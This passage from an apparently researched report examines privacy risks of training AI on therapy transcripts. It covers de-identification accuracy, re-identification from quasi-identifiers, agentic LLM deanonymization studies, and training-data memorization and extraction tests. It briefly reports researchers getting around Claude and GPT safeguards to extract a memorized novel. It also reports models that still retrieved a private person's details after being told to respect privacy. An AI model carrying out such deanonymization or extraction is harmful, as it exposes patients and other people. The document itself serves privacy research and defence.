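De-identification software can expose patients by missing identifying details (low recall) or damage the text by removing other words (low precision). *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) measured recall and precision on 204 letters referring patients to rheumatologists and 2,000 hospital discharge summaries. The researchers filled these documents with invented identifiers, so they knew what the software should find. The tools tested included Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft; ClinicalBERT, a tagger trained on hospital notes; and Llama 3.3, a large language model prompted with one example.

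| Software | Recall, letters | Precision, letters | Recall, summaries | Precision, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 76% | 17% | 80% | 34% |
| ClinicalBERT | 93% | 20% | 95% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 | 99% | 75% | 94% | 73% |

Precision was especially low on the letters, partly because the researchers had chosen to keep doctors' names and counted removing them as an error. ClinicalBERT had an advantage on the discharge summaries because its developers had trained it on notes from the same collection. Llama missed 66 identifying tokens across all the letters, about one for every three letters, but it missed more than four per discharge summary. Presidio had the lowest recall in both tests. Pillai and colleagues used it on their real therapy sessions after transcribing them locally.

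Recall also depends on the kind of identifier. *SHIELD* (2026) tested four language models on varied clinical notes. The best model found 98% of dates and 95% of patients' names, but only 66% of locations.

Results from different studies are hard to compare. In their survey of earlier work, Aghakasiri and colleagues list two teams that tested GPT-4 on versions of the same benchmark without giving it examples. One reported an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) of 0.58 and the other 0.99. Some studies report only accuracy, which is a poor measure of how well a tool finds something rare. Presidio was 92% accurate on the discharge summaries but missed a fifth of the identifiers.

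The human annotations used to test de-identification software can also be wrong. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) describes identifiers that both the software and the annotations had missed. These misses aren't counted as errors, so the software's published recall may be too high.

None of these scores comes from real therapy sessions. The closest is from Roller and colleagues, whose tagger reached an F1 of 0.95 in English across all their artificial conversations, counting partial matches and ignoring whether it chose the right label. Taggers may also be less accurate on long transcripts. Aghakasiri and colleagues found that F1 fell by 5% to 25% as documents got longer, and the German sessions in *Mind Companion* averaged more than twice the length of their longest document, which had about 4,500 words. Splitting a transcript into short pieces may help, although the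 software then has less context.

Small differences in recall matter a lot over a long record. If a patient's record contains 200 identifying mentions and the software finds each one independently with probability r, it will miss 200 × (1 − r) of them on average, and the chance that it misses none is r²⁰⁰.

| Recall | Average number missed | Chance of missing none |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
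| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

A full course of therapy may contain many more mentions of identifying details. With 32 sessions and 50 mentions in each, even 99.9% recall gives only a 20% chance of catching them all.

In practice the errors aren't independent. A tagger that misses an unusual surname once will probably miss it again, so the misses collect in fewer records than you would expect from the table, but those records may show the same name a dozen times. People with unusual names would then bear more of the risk, and their names are also easier to trace. Many misses are harmless, though, since a leftover "March 3" reveals much less than a leftover surname.

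### A passage that passes Safe Harbor

Perfect recall wouldn't solve the problem, because it only measures whether the software found what someone told it to look for. Here is an invented passage from a therapy session:

> I'm 34, I've got the twins, and I'd been a nurse at Larkfield Clinic in Dayton, Ohio, for nine years. On March 3 Denise told us the clinic was closing and they were letting us all go. Kevin said at least I'd be home more. I sat in the parking lot for two hours because I couldn't face telling my mother, who'd paid for nursing school.

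Software that finds every Safe Harbor identifier would produce this:

> I'm 34, I've got the twins, and I'd been a nurse at [ORGANIZATION] in [CITY], Ohio, for nine years. On [DATE] [NAME] told us the clinic was closing and they were letting us all go. [NAME] said at least I'd be home more. I sat in the parking lot for two hours because I couldn't face telling my mother, who'd paid for nursing school.

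The software has removed the clinic, the city, the date and two first names. It has kept the patient's age, state, occupation and length of service, as well as her twins, the closure of her clinic and her mother's help with nursing school. None of these details is unique by itself, so the passage passes Safe Harbor unless the company actually knows that together they identify her. Anyone who worked with her would probably recognize her from the first two sentences. A stranger would have to do some research, which is what re-identification experiments test. Replacing the removed details with invented ones, such as a new name for Kevin, wouldn't help because the rest of her story would stay the same.

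The company could also delete the details that Roller and colleagues mark, such as ages, occupations and relationships. The passage would then begin "I'm [AGE], I've got [RELATION], and I'd been [PROFESSION]". This is much safer, but a good therapist would probably ask about the mother who paid for nursing school, and a model can't learn why if the transcript no longer mentions the mother or nursing.

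One compromise is to make the wording vaguer, so that the patient is "in my thirties", has "young children" and has "worked in health care for years". *Local Language Models for Context-Aware Adaptive Anonymization of Sensitive Text* (Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among substitution, rewriting, vaguer wording and deletion according to how identifying a detail is. The researchers tested it on interviews about work, in which a phrase like "the only woman who is an IT manager in our department" can identify someone without naming her. In a sample of 20 transcripts, a small model on an ordinary computer found over 91% of the sensitive details, more than a human reviewer did, although it also flagged more harmless ones. This suggests that checking by hand isn't reliable either. But workplace interviews are less intimate than therapy, and missing up to 9%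 of such details in a 10,000-word interview could still leave enough to recognize someone.

### What the text loses

De-identification software also deletes text that doesn't identify anyone. Aghakasiri and colleagues sampled 500 of these wrong removals for each of three tools on each type of document, and a computer scientist and a physician judged whether each one changed something clinically relevant. Of Llama's wrong removals, 18% did so in the referral letters and 50% in the discharge summaries. The worst result was 89%, for the tool Deidentify on the summaries. Physicians rated most of the relevant changes as serious.

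These percentages are shares of the wrong removals only. Llama wrongly removed 2,404 tokens from the letters. If the sample was typical, these removals damaged about two clinically relevant details per letter.

An earlier automatic measure of this damage compares the diagnosis codes that a program predicts from a note before and after de-identification. It misses changes to a patient's family situation or employment, because these usually leave the codes the same. This is a serious gap for therapy, since patients often come to discuss their marriage or job. Aghakasiri and colleagues propose replacing it with Clinical Information Retention Evaluation (CIRE). CIRE aligns the original and edited text in pieces of about 20 tokens, and a language model judges whether each edit changed anything clinically meaningful. A note's score is the share of its text that kept its meaning.

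CIRE scores correlated fairly well with human judgments on the letters (0.78) but less well on the discharge summaries (0.40). The older measure's correlations were −0.34 and 0.04. The tools kept roughly 95% of the clinical information in the letters, as measured by CIRE. But a transcript can keep 95% of its meaning and still lose the one event that explains the rest, which an average can hide.

### Rewriting the story

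If a patient's story itself identifies them, a company can change the story. *Anonpsy* (Lim and Kim, 2026) describes a three-step system that does this for psychiatric case histories.

- A language model turns the case into a graph, a network of diagnoses, symptoms, treatments and past illnesses. Links record which treatment was for which condition and what caused what, and each event has a time in days before or after the clinic visit. The model splits the setting of each symptom into a situation, a thought, an emotion and a behaviour.
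- The system alters the identifying parts. It changes age, sex, ethnicity and occupation within limits that keep the diagnosis possible, swaps test scores for others in the same clinical range, and invents new situations in which the symptoms appear. It leaves the timing and the links alone.
- The model writes a new case history from the altered graph.

A rewrite might change the nurse into a 39-year-old bookkeeper who sits in a stairwell after her firm moves away, unable to tell her brother that she lost her job. This would keep the job loss, the shame and the avoidance, but the nurse's former colleagues would have much less to recognize.

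Lim and Kim tested Anonpsy on 90 published teaching cases. For comparison, they had the language model that Anonpsy uses rewrite each case without a graph, using a careful prompt and a second pass to remove anything recognizable. Psychiatrists read an original and then both rewritten versions in random order, and rated each version's re-identification risk from 1 (none) to 5 (very high). Over 50 comparisons, Anonpsy averaged 1.54 and the plain rewriting 2.80. No Anonpsy version scored above 3. In 41 of the 50 comparisons, the psychiatrists thought the plain rewriting was closer to the original.

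The researchers also scored how similar each altered text was to the original, with identical texts scoring 1. Texts with identifiers masked in the usual way scored 0.90, while those altered by Anonpsy scored 0.72. This is consistent with the nurse's passage, where masking left the story intact.

Anonpsy may lose some clinical meaning. When GPT-5 diagnosed the cases from the text, it scored 0.67 on the originals, 0.62 on the masked versions and 0.57 on Anonpsy's, where 1 is a perfect match. Lim and Kim conclude that their system preserves diagnoses, because pairwise tests in a second analysis found no significant difference between Anonpsy's versions and the originals. But with 90 cases, the tests could have missed a real difference, and the average did fall. Five psychiatrists who diagnosed ten of the cases did about as well with Anonpsy's versions as with the originals.

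Some patients can still be recognized by their illness. Two psychiatrists gave one Anonpsy version a risk of 3 because the patient had Lyme disease, which they thought colleagues would remember. A patient with severe contamination fears and cleaning rituals also still came to mind after the system changed the surrounding details. The unchanged timing is another weakness because a relative may well remember two hospital stays seven weeks apart.

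The psychiatrists judged how recognizable the cases were but didn't try to trace anybody. The originals were tidy teaching cases, and the study excluded a couples-therapy case because the system is designed for one patient per record. Anonpsy also produces case histories rather than conversations, which is the biggest obstacle for a company that wants to train a chatbot. To use the same idea on transcripts, someone would have to build a graph that also records what the therapist did at each turn and why, then show that the regenerated dialogue still contains good therapy.

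## Identifying patients from what remains

Quasi-identifiers are details that don't identify anyone on their own but can when combined. The invented passage about the laid-off nurse still contains several after software has removed everything on the Safe Harbor list.

### How ordinary details combine

Suppose that the nurse lives in a state of 5 million people. Suppose also that the details in her transcript are independent, meaning that a person who has one of them is no more or less likely to have another. The expected number of people who fit the whole description is then

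matches = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

where N is the population and each p is the share of people with one of the k details. The shares in this table are made up.

| Detail | Share of people | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Is a woman | 0.5 | 2,500,000 |
| Is in her thirties | 0.13 | 325,000 |
| Is a nurse | 0.02 | 6,500 |
| Has twins | 0.02 | 130 |
| Lost her job when her workplace closed | 0.01 | 1.3 |

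Five unremarkable details leave about one person. (Ohio has nearly 12 million people, so there they would leave about three.)

The nurse certainly exists, so her protection depends on how many other people fit the description, which averages 1.3. The chance that nobody else fits is e^(−1.3), or about 27%. A stranger who found everyone who fits and picked one at random would be right about 56% of the time. The table also overstates her protection, because the transcript gives her exact age. If a tenth of people in their thirties are 34, the average number of others falls to 0.13, and a random pick would be right 94% of the time.

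Real details aren't independent. If nine in ten nurses are women, a reader who knows that the patient is a nurse narrows the search very little by learning that she is a woman. The right multiplier is 0.9 instead of 0.5, and the last figure in the table rises to 2.3. For a male nurse, the multiplier would be 0.1 and the figure would fall to 0.26. Simple multiplication can therefore make a patient look either more or less exposed than they are.

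Researchers can avoid this problem by counting how many real people match a patient's details. *PrivMeSA* (2026) checks details from emergency department visits against a hospital registry of 205,504 patients, and treats a patient as re-identified if no more than ten people match. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets the limit at a one-in-five chance of picking the right person. But this method can't check details that no registry records, such as whose mother paid for nursing school.

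Correlations between details also let a model predict what the software removed. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used standard software to remove the identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital, then trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient, including sex, borough and type of insurance. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the model scored 78 at predicting the borough from de-identified notes, only slightly lower than the 83 it scored from the originals.

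Jiang and colleagues then calculated the chance that someone who had the full list of patients could use these predictions to pick the right one. It was at most 0.34%, compared with 0.0091% for someone who guessed the most common value of each fact. That is low for any one patient, but at that rate roughly 170 people would be identified in a collection of about 50,000. Few attackers would have the full list, but the attack used only six broad facts and ignored the patient's story, which makes up most of a therapy transcript.

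### Searching for a stranger

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried to identify some of the 125 scientists in the collection. A language model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and a second model with web access looked for publications that matched each project. The second model was very confident about seven matches. Li compared those interviews with the publications by hand and accepted six. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

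Those 24 interviews were the easiest targets, and the six matches were only about 5% of all the scientists. Finding the publication doesn't always reveal the speaker, since most papers have several authors, but some of the six were theses, which have only one author.

In several interviews, the interviewer's follow-up questions drew out enough details to identify the project, though no single answer was enough on its own. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, Li said that people share information gradually and may not realize how much they have shared. A therapist's questions may draw out details in the same way over a year.

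Li asked Anthropic to take the interviews down, at least temporarily, and to ask the participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The company clarified this in the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026. A spokesperson told the university that Anthropic follows "rigorous de-identification protocols" in research where people expect anonymity.

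This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about consent if the participants understood what they were agreeing to. Talkspace couldn't give the same answer, because its patients haven't agreed to publication and its defence of training depends on the data being anonymous.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested a different system on the same interviews, choosing 33 scientists who talked about their past research. The system named 11 people and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine names correct and found the other two conflicted with the transcripts. They couldn't fully verify any matches because they had no list of the participants' real names.

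They therefore also tested the system on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they knew because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and had the system try to identify the person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 per person. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide, so Lermen and colleagues warn that these users were much easier to identify than most people who post under a pseudonym.

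One in ten of the names the system gave for Hacker News users belonged to somebody else. If the text were a therapy transcript, a wrong match could attribute a patient's affair or addiction to a person who had never been in therapy.

Another of their experiments measured how much additional text improves matching. The researchers split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets, one from a large general forum and one from smaller film forums, and tried to match the sets among 9,781 users. They adjusted the system so that 90% of its matches were correct. It then matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A full course of therapy, at roughly 360,000 words, probably gives an attacker far more to match than posts about films do, provided that the attacker has something to compare it with.

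A larger pool of candidates gave people only limited protection from being identified. When the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts, increasing the pool from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts reduced the share of correct matches from 68% to 55%.

Anthropic had redacted its interviews only lightly. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested more thorough masking on artificial interviews based on public information about real people. They made 822 interviews and masked the names and other entities in a sample. For 85.3% of the sample, at least one of their attacking systems still identified the subject. An average patient would be harder to find, since the interviews were built from facts available online. Some models also named the subjects of 15% to 28% of the interviews without searching, which suggests that a number of the subjects were fairly well known. But the result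 is strong evidence that masking names doesn't hide a person whose story is already public.

Wen and Li also instructed the systems to respect privacy. This stopped some of them from naming anyone, but those systems still retrieved information about the right person in up to 62% of the interviews. A user who saw the search results could then identify the person.

### What the 74% figure means

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, report that a commercial tool on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, failed to protect 74% of the information in a medical dataset. This doesn't mean that someone could identify 74% of the patients. The figure comes from a test with four steps:

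1. A language model splits each original record into single claims, such as "she drinks one glass of wine daily".
2. The attacker gets three of these claims, chosen at random and reworded, as if a friend had mentioned them.
3. A search program looks through the de-identified records for the one that best fits the three claims.
4. A language model compares that record with the original, claim by claim. The score is 0 if the record gives the same information and 1 if it doesn't support the claim at all.

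The average score after using the Azure tool was 0.26, which gives 74% (1 − 0.26). But the untouched records scored 0.15, so by the same calculation only 85% of the information was available with no protection, and the tool reduced that to 74%. The records were questions from the US medical licensing exam, not real patients' notes. A question that begins "A 24-year-old woman comes to the physician" has few identifiers to remove, and a de-identification tool is supposed to leave the medical facts alone.

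The search program's success rate is more useful for judging the risk to patients. It found the right record 92% of the time when the records were untouched and 79% of the time after the Azure tool had processed them. Two methods that removed or blurred more of the text reduced the rate to about 55%, but they also made the text less useful. A model answered 67% of the exam questions correctly with the Azure tool's version and 62% with theirs. With real conversations between people and ChatGPT, the search program found the right record 82% of the time after the Azure tool had processed them.

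Three ordinary facts about a person are often enough to find their record, if the attacker has the collection and the person is in it. A friend, colleague or relative could easily know three.

### People who already know the patient

The nurse's partner, Kevin, could identify her without searching the web, because he knows about the twins, the clinic and who paid for nursing school, and he was there when she came home. He also has more to learn from the transcript than a stranger does, because it includes what she told her therapist about him. An ex-husband in a custody dispute or an employer facing a lawsuit could have a similar interest in a patient's transcript.

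A reader who knows the patient can identify her much more easily. A former colleague who recognizes the clinic's closure has to choose among perhaps 40 people who lost their jobs, rather than 5 million. With the made-up shares from the table, there is about a 90% chance that none of the other 39 is both in their thirties and a parent of twins.

Removing these clues requires knowing what an acquaintance would notice. The 2026 review *Barriers to sharing qualitative interview data and suggestions to overcome them* describes "insiders" who know a participant's story. An insider may recognize the speaker from a turn of phrase that the researcher left in the transcript because it meant nothing to them.

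Some evidence from hospitals is reassuring. In 2014, Meystre, Shen and colleagues, in *Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?*, gave 19 doctors the discharge summaries of 86 patients who had recently stayed in the doctors' own department. Software had replaced the identifiers with invented ones, and at least two doctors read each summary. The doctors thought they recognized four patients, but they had the wrong name or couldn't remember the name, and nobody identified a patient correctly.

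There were no successes in 86 summaries, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Many of the doctors had spent only a few weeks in the department during the previous six months, and they saw many patients with similar illnesses. Kevin has one partner and would probably remember the day she lost her job better than a doctor would remember one patient's scan.

People are much better at identifying patients when they have only a few candidates and know what to expect. In the simulated ward of *Designing privacy-friendly digital whiteboards for mediation of clinical progress*, staff who saw updates such as "one of the patients at this ward has taken new X-Ray images" could usually tell which patient it was. One nurse said that with eight patients in her unit, she would understand whom the information was about.

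The closest evidence for psychiatric text is the risk ratings that Lim and Kim collected from psychiatrists. A score of 3 on their scale means that a knowledgeable insider could plausibly connect the text to a particular person. The cases that a language model had rewritten without a graph had a median score of 3.

### How much of this applies to therapy archives

No published study seems to have tried to re-identify patients from real therapy transcripts or psychiatric notes. The closest work on real psychiatric records is a 2013 audit from London, *Development and evaluation of a de-identification procedure for a case register*. In one patient's notes out of 500, it found enough leftover identifying material to count as a breach. This is a good result for the software, but the audit looked for names and similar details that the software should have removed, and didn't test whether the rest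 of the notes revealed who the patient was.

Quasi-identifiers survive in real de-identified transcripts. For *Association of Health Care Work With Anxiety and Depression*, a therapy platform removed names, places, dates and other identifiers from its patients' transcripts before giving them to the researchers. The researchers then used software to pick out patients' specific health care occupations from the text. This helped them study health care workers during the COVID-19 pandemic without having to read many transcripts, but it also shows that a nurse's occupation can remain in a de-identified transcript and that software can find it.

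The success rates for scientists probably overstate what a stranger could do with an ordinary therapy transcript. Scientists describe work that they publish under their own names, often in technical terms that few other people use. A patient is more likely to talk about things no website records, such as a fight with her sister. But patients also mention some public events, such as a clinic closing, a court case or a death in the family. A local news story about the closure and a LinkedIn profile that lists nine years at the clinic could be enough to identify a nurse who worked there. The risk of being identified therefore varies a lot between patients, and an average would hide those most at risk.

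Anthropic's interviews were also on the web for anyone to download, but a company's therapy archive is not. To read it, an attacker has to work for the company, receive a copy from it, break in or obtain the records through a court. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, make the strongest case that such barriers work. They cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. Only one of the six used data de-identified to a recognized standard, and that attack identified about one person in 7,700. They conclude that the risk from de-identified clinical text is "very low" if approved researchers can read it only inside a secure system. Some of the team work for organizations that run such systems.

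They estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker notices it and that the attacker gets access at all. This works for a leftover surname, but it doesn't cover the nurse, whose passage has no missed identifiers. Ford and colleagues discuss unusual life events separately, such as living on the 14th floor of a block with a broken lift. They say an attacker could use such details to identify only one person at a time. That was a substantial protection when each attempt took an investigator hours. Trying 10,000 patients would cost $10,000 to $40,000 at the $1 to $4 per person that Lermen and colleagues paid, although many attempts would fail.

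Access controls protect less against people who are allowed to read the transcripts and happen to know a patient. Such a reader could be an employee of the company, a therapist who sees a colleague's de-identified transcripts and lives in the same small town as the patient, or a patient's former colleague who works for a contractor that labels transcripts for training. They could recognize the patient without bringing in outside data or running a search, so a computer system would have trouble telling recognition from ordinary reading.

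These results also understate what current models can do, because Li's study and the one by Lermen and colleagues both used models from around the end of 2025, and those available now are much more capable. Lermen and colleagues also found that letting the same model reason for longer increased the share of LinkedIn profiles it matched from 36% to 45%, at a setting where 99% of its matches were correct. Li expects more of the scientists to become identifiable as they publish the work they described. A patient can also become identifiable if their divorce reaches court or their employer's closure makes the news a year after the session. As models improve, a company can retest the transcripts on its own servers and remove more details, but it can't do that with copies it has already given away.

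## How language models memorize text and how it is measured

A language model memorizes a passage when training leaves enough information in its weights to reproduce that passage. Researchers have mostly studied memorization of news articles, e-mails and books, so their results are more useful for explaining how it happens than for predicting how often a model trained on therapy records would leak text from them.

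### Why training stores rare details

Training lowers the loss by raising the score of the correct token at each position. The increase is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token.

Suppose a patient says, "After my brother died I couldn't go back to the quarry." If the model gives "to" a probability of 90% after "go back", training pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.1. If it gives "quarry" a probability of 0.1%, the push is 0.999, about ten times as strong. Other people's transcripts help the model predict "to" but not "quarry", so it can lower its loss on "quarry" only by storing something about this passage. Unpredictable words like this in therapy transcripts are often private details.

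Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, examined tokens that three fine-tuned models still predicted incorrectly after training. The correct token had moved up the model's ranking 50% to 69% of the time in training texts, and 40% to 52% of the time in texts outside the training data. Where the models predicted correctly, the gap between the two kinds of text was four to six times smaller. A model can therefore retain traces of a private detail that it would not yet repeat.

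In *AI Safety*, a thesis on memorization in fine-tuned models, Savine (2024) points out that, in theory, a model lowers its loss most by memorizing the next token after every passage in the training set. Models don't have the capacity to do that when the training set is huge. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on real text memorized until they reached capacity, then began to replace details with general patterns.

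If that figure holds for larger models, a model with 8 billion weights can store about 29 billion bits. That is an average of about 0.002 bits per token for 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text, but some passages take up far more storage per token than the average.

### What makes memorization more likely

Repeating text in the training data greatly increases how much of it a model memorizes. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, planted invented eight-digit ID numbers in a fine-tuning set and trained an adapter on it for three epochs. Each number contained 26.4 bits of information. On average, the adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the set, 18.9 bits if it appeared four times and 23.8 bits if it appeared 16 times. At those averages, the model's chance of giving the right number when asked is about one in 4 million, one in 180 and one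 in six, respectively.

A patient may mention the same dead brother in 30 sessions. Developers can add more repetition when they split a session into pairs of dialogue history and reply, because every pair then includes the start of the session. If they compute the loss on the whole pair, a session with 20 counsellor replies trains the model on its opening lines 20 times per epoch.

Each additional epoch, or pass through the training data, also repeats every text. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained one small model for one epoch on a full dataset and another for two epochs on half of it, so both processed the same number of tokens. A test for telling training texts from other texts scored 0.62 on the first model and 0.74 on the second, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

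Larger models can store more rare passages. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave models of three sizes the openings of 10,000 e-mails from their training data. The model with 1 billion weights completed 0.76% of them word for word, compared with 1.3% for the model with 2.8 billion and 3.07% for the model with 12 billion.

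A longer prompt makes a stored passage easier to extract, though it doesn't change what the weights store. Thousands of people might say "I couldn't go back to" and finish the sentence differently. If the prompt also includes a patient's previous 200 words about an accident, only one continuation from the training data fits. An ex-husband who has kept some of the patient's messages could supply such a prompt, but a stranger usually couldn't.

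### Exposure of a planted secret

One way to test for memorization is to plant a random secret in the training data. For example, a tester adds the sentence "My locker code is 482913" and trains the model. The tester then has the model assign a probability to the sentence with each of the million possible six-digit codes, and ranks the codes from most to least likely. The exposure of the real code is

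exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

If the real code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1), or about 19.9 bits. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10 bits. A model that has retained nothing about the code is equally likely to give it any rank, so its exposure would be less than 1 bit half the time.

A company could plant random codes for invented patients in its training data, some once and others 20 times, to find out how often text can be repeated before the model memorizes it. Because the codes are random, the model can't score well by making plausible guesses. The test is less informative for stories because there is no list of a million alternative accounts of a patient's affair to rank the real one against.

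### Extraction from a true opening

The standard extraction test gives the model the first 50 tokens (about 37 words) of a 100-token passage from its training text and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. The extraction rate is the share of passages that the model completes, so the 1.3% for the e-mails means about 130 out of 10,000.

Testers usually have the model choose the most likely token at every step, which gives the same answer each time but can miss memorized text. In one example from Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, the model reproduced 36 tokens correctly, but it ranked the next correct token second, so its answer diverged from the passage at that point. Chatbots normally pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. With a common version of that method, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole passage on each try.

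To get the probability of a passage, the tester multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 99%, the passage has a probability of about 61%. If each has 90%, it falls to 0.5%. The chance that a passage with probability p appears at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A passage that a model has a 1% chance of producing on each try has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. With enough tries, the extraction rate for the model with 2.8 billion weights rose from 1.3% to about 9%. Someone trying to extract a passage also has to recognize it among the wrong outputs, which is easier if they already know part of the patient's story.

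Exact matching can also miss leaks, because a chatbot can reveal a patient's affair without repeating the record word for word. Savine gives an example in which a medical report ends "maternal nimesulide use" and the model writes "maternal use of nimesulide". The meaning is the same, but the longest matching run of words covers only 54% of the text.

### Telling memorization from good prediction

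A model can reproduce text it has never seen if the text is predictable enough. Many therapists say "It sounds like you're being very hard on yourself", so a model that completes this sentence hasn't necessarily memorized anyone's session.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that testers should always run the same test on similar text from outside the training set. They tested a model with public training data on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 newer ones. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it completed 7.5% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. About a quarter of the apparent extraction would therefore have happened even if the model had not trained on the passages. With 50 tokens, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and almost none of the newer ones.

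A company that tests a therapy model therefore needs comparison transcripts that come from similar patients and therapists and that it kept out of training. The model also must not have seen their content in other sources. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes removing many e-mails from a comparison set because they contained news articles that the model had probably seen elsewhere.

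A model can memorize text that is nearly impossible to extract by prompting it. Cooper and colleagues tested a model with 70 billion weights on *The Da Vinci Code*, counting a passage as memorized if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage of a newer book by the same author. The model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but someone making up to 100,000 tries per passage could reliably extract only 12.3% of the novel word for word. The memorized passages with the lowest probability would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries. The European Data Protection Board considers how likely it is that someone could extract personal data, so a company could have a good defence even if its model had memorized some patients' words.

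### Membership inference

Membership inference asks only whether a particular text was in the training set. A simple version compares the probability of the text under the original model and the fine-tuned one:

ratio = P(text | original model) ÷ P(text | fine-tuned model)

Suppose the original model gives a patient's message a probability of one in 10 billion, and the fine-tuned model gives it one in a million. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 1/10,000, which suggests that the message was in the fine-tuning set. Fine-tuning also teaches the model how patients at that clinic write, so the probability of a message from another patient there, which the company didn't use, might rise from one in 10 billion to one in 5 billion. The ratio for that message would be 1/2.

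Ilić and colleagues get better results by looking only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model predicts incorrectly. They add up the increases in those tokens' log-probabilities since fine-tuning and divide by the total of the decreases. A high score suggests that the text was in the training data. If three such tokens changed by +2.0, +0.5 and −0.5, the score is 2.5 ÷ 0.5, or 5.

Researchers often report a test's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training set. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a high AUC can still wrongly flag many outside texts, so many researchers also report how many training texts it finds when it wrongly flags only 1% of the others.

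The test requires the text itself or something close to it. An employer who only suspects that someone was in therapy can't run it, but a lawyer who has obtained the person's messages can. A patient could also run it to find out whether a company had trained on her messages, although de-identification would have changed the company's copy and weakened the signal.

Membership inference works poorly on ordinary pretraining. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained over 4,000 models to run one of the strongest known tests, and its AUC stayed below 0.7 on models trained for one pass over a dataset of typical size. Morris and colleagues found that membership inference gets harder as the training dataset grows, and predicted that most current models have trained on too much text for it to work reliably on an average passage.

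Membership inference can succeed on texts that are hard to extract. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues' test ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of those would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success.

### From planted secrets to deployed chatbots

Researchers developed most of these methods between 2019 and 2023. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019) introduced exposure. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, used membership inference to pick out likely training passages, and found people's names and contact details among them. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that extraction increased with model size, prompt length and the number of times a passage was repeated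 in the training data. Nasr and colleagues (2023) extracted training text from a deployed version of ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts.

More recent work has recovered much longer texts. For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They used the models' ordinary interfaces, which gave no token probabilities. Their best runs recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around safeguards in the Claude and GPT models but not in the other two. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less.

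These results show that safeguards in a commercial product don't reliably prevent it from reproducing memorized text, but not that a therapy chatbot would reproduce a session. Websites quote and copy a famous novel many times, and the researchers knew how it began. A therapy transcript normally exists in one archive, and few people know its opening lines.

### How fine-tuning differs from pretraining

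Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining and often repeats it for several epochs, so the model has much more storage for each passage and more chances to memorize it. The 8-billion-weight model that had 0.002 bits of storage per token in pretraining would have about 64 bits per token for a fine-tuning set of 450 million tokens, which may be the size of Talkspace's. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 takes only 17 bits. The model can't use all of that storage because its weights already hold what it learned in pretraining, but limited storage no longer does much to prevent memorization.

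Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 short news passages for up to three epochs, once by adjusting all the weights and once by adjusting only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter). The table gives the share of training passages that their test identified while wrongly flagging 1% of passages outside the training set.

| Model | All weights | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
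| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
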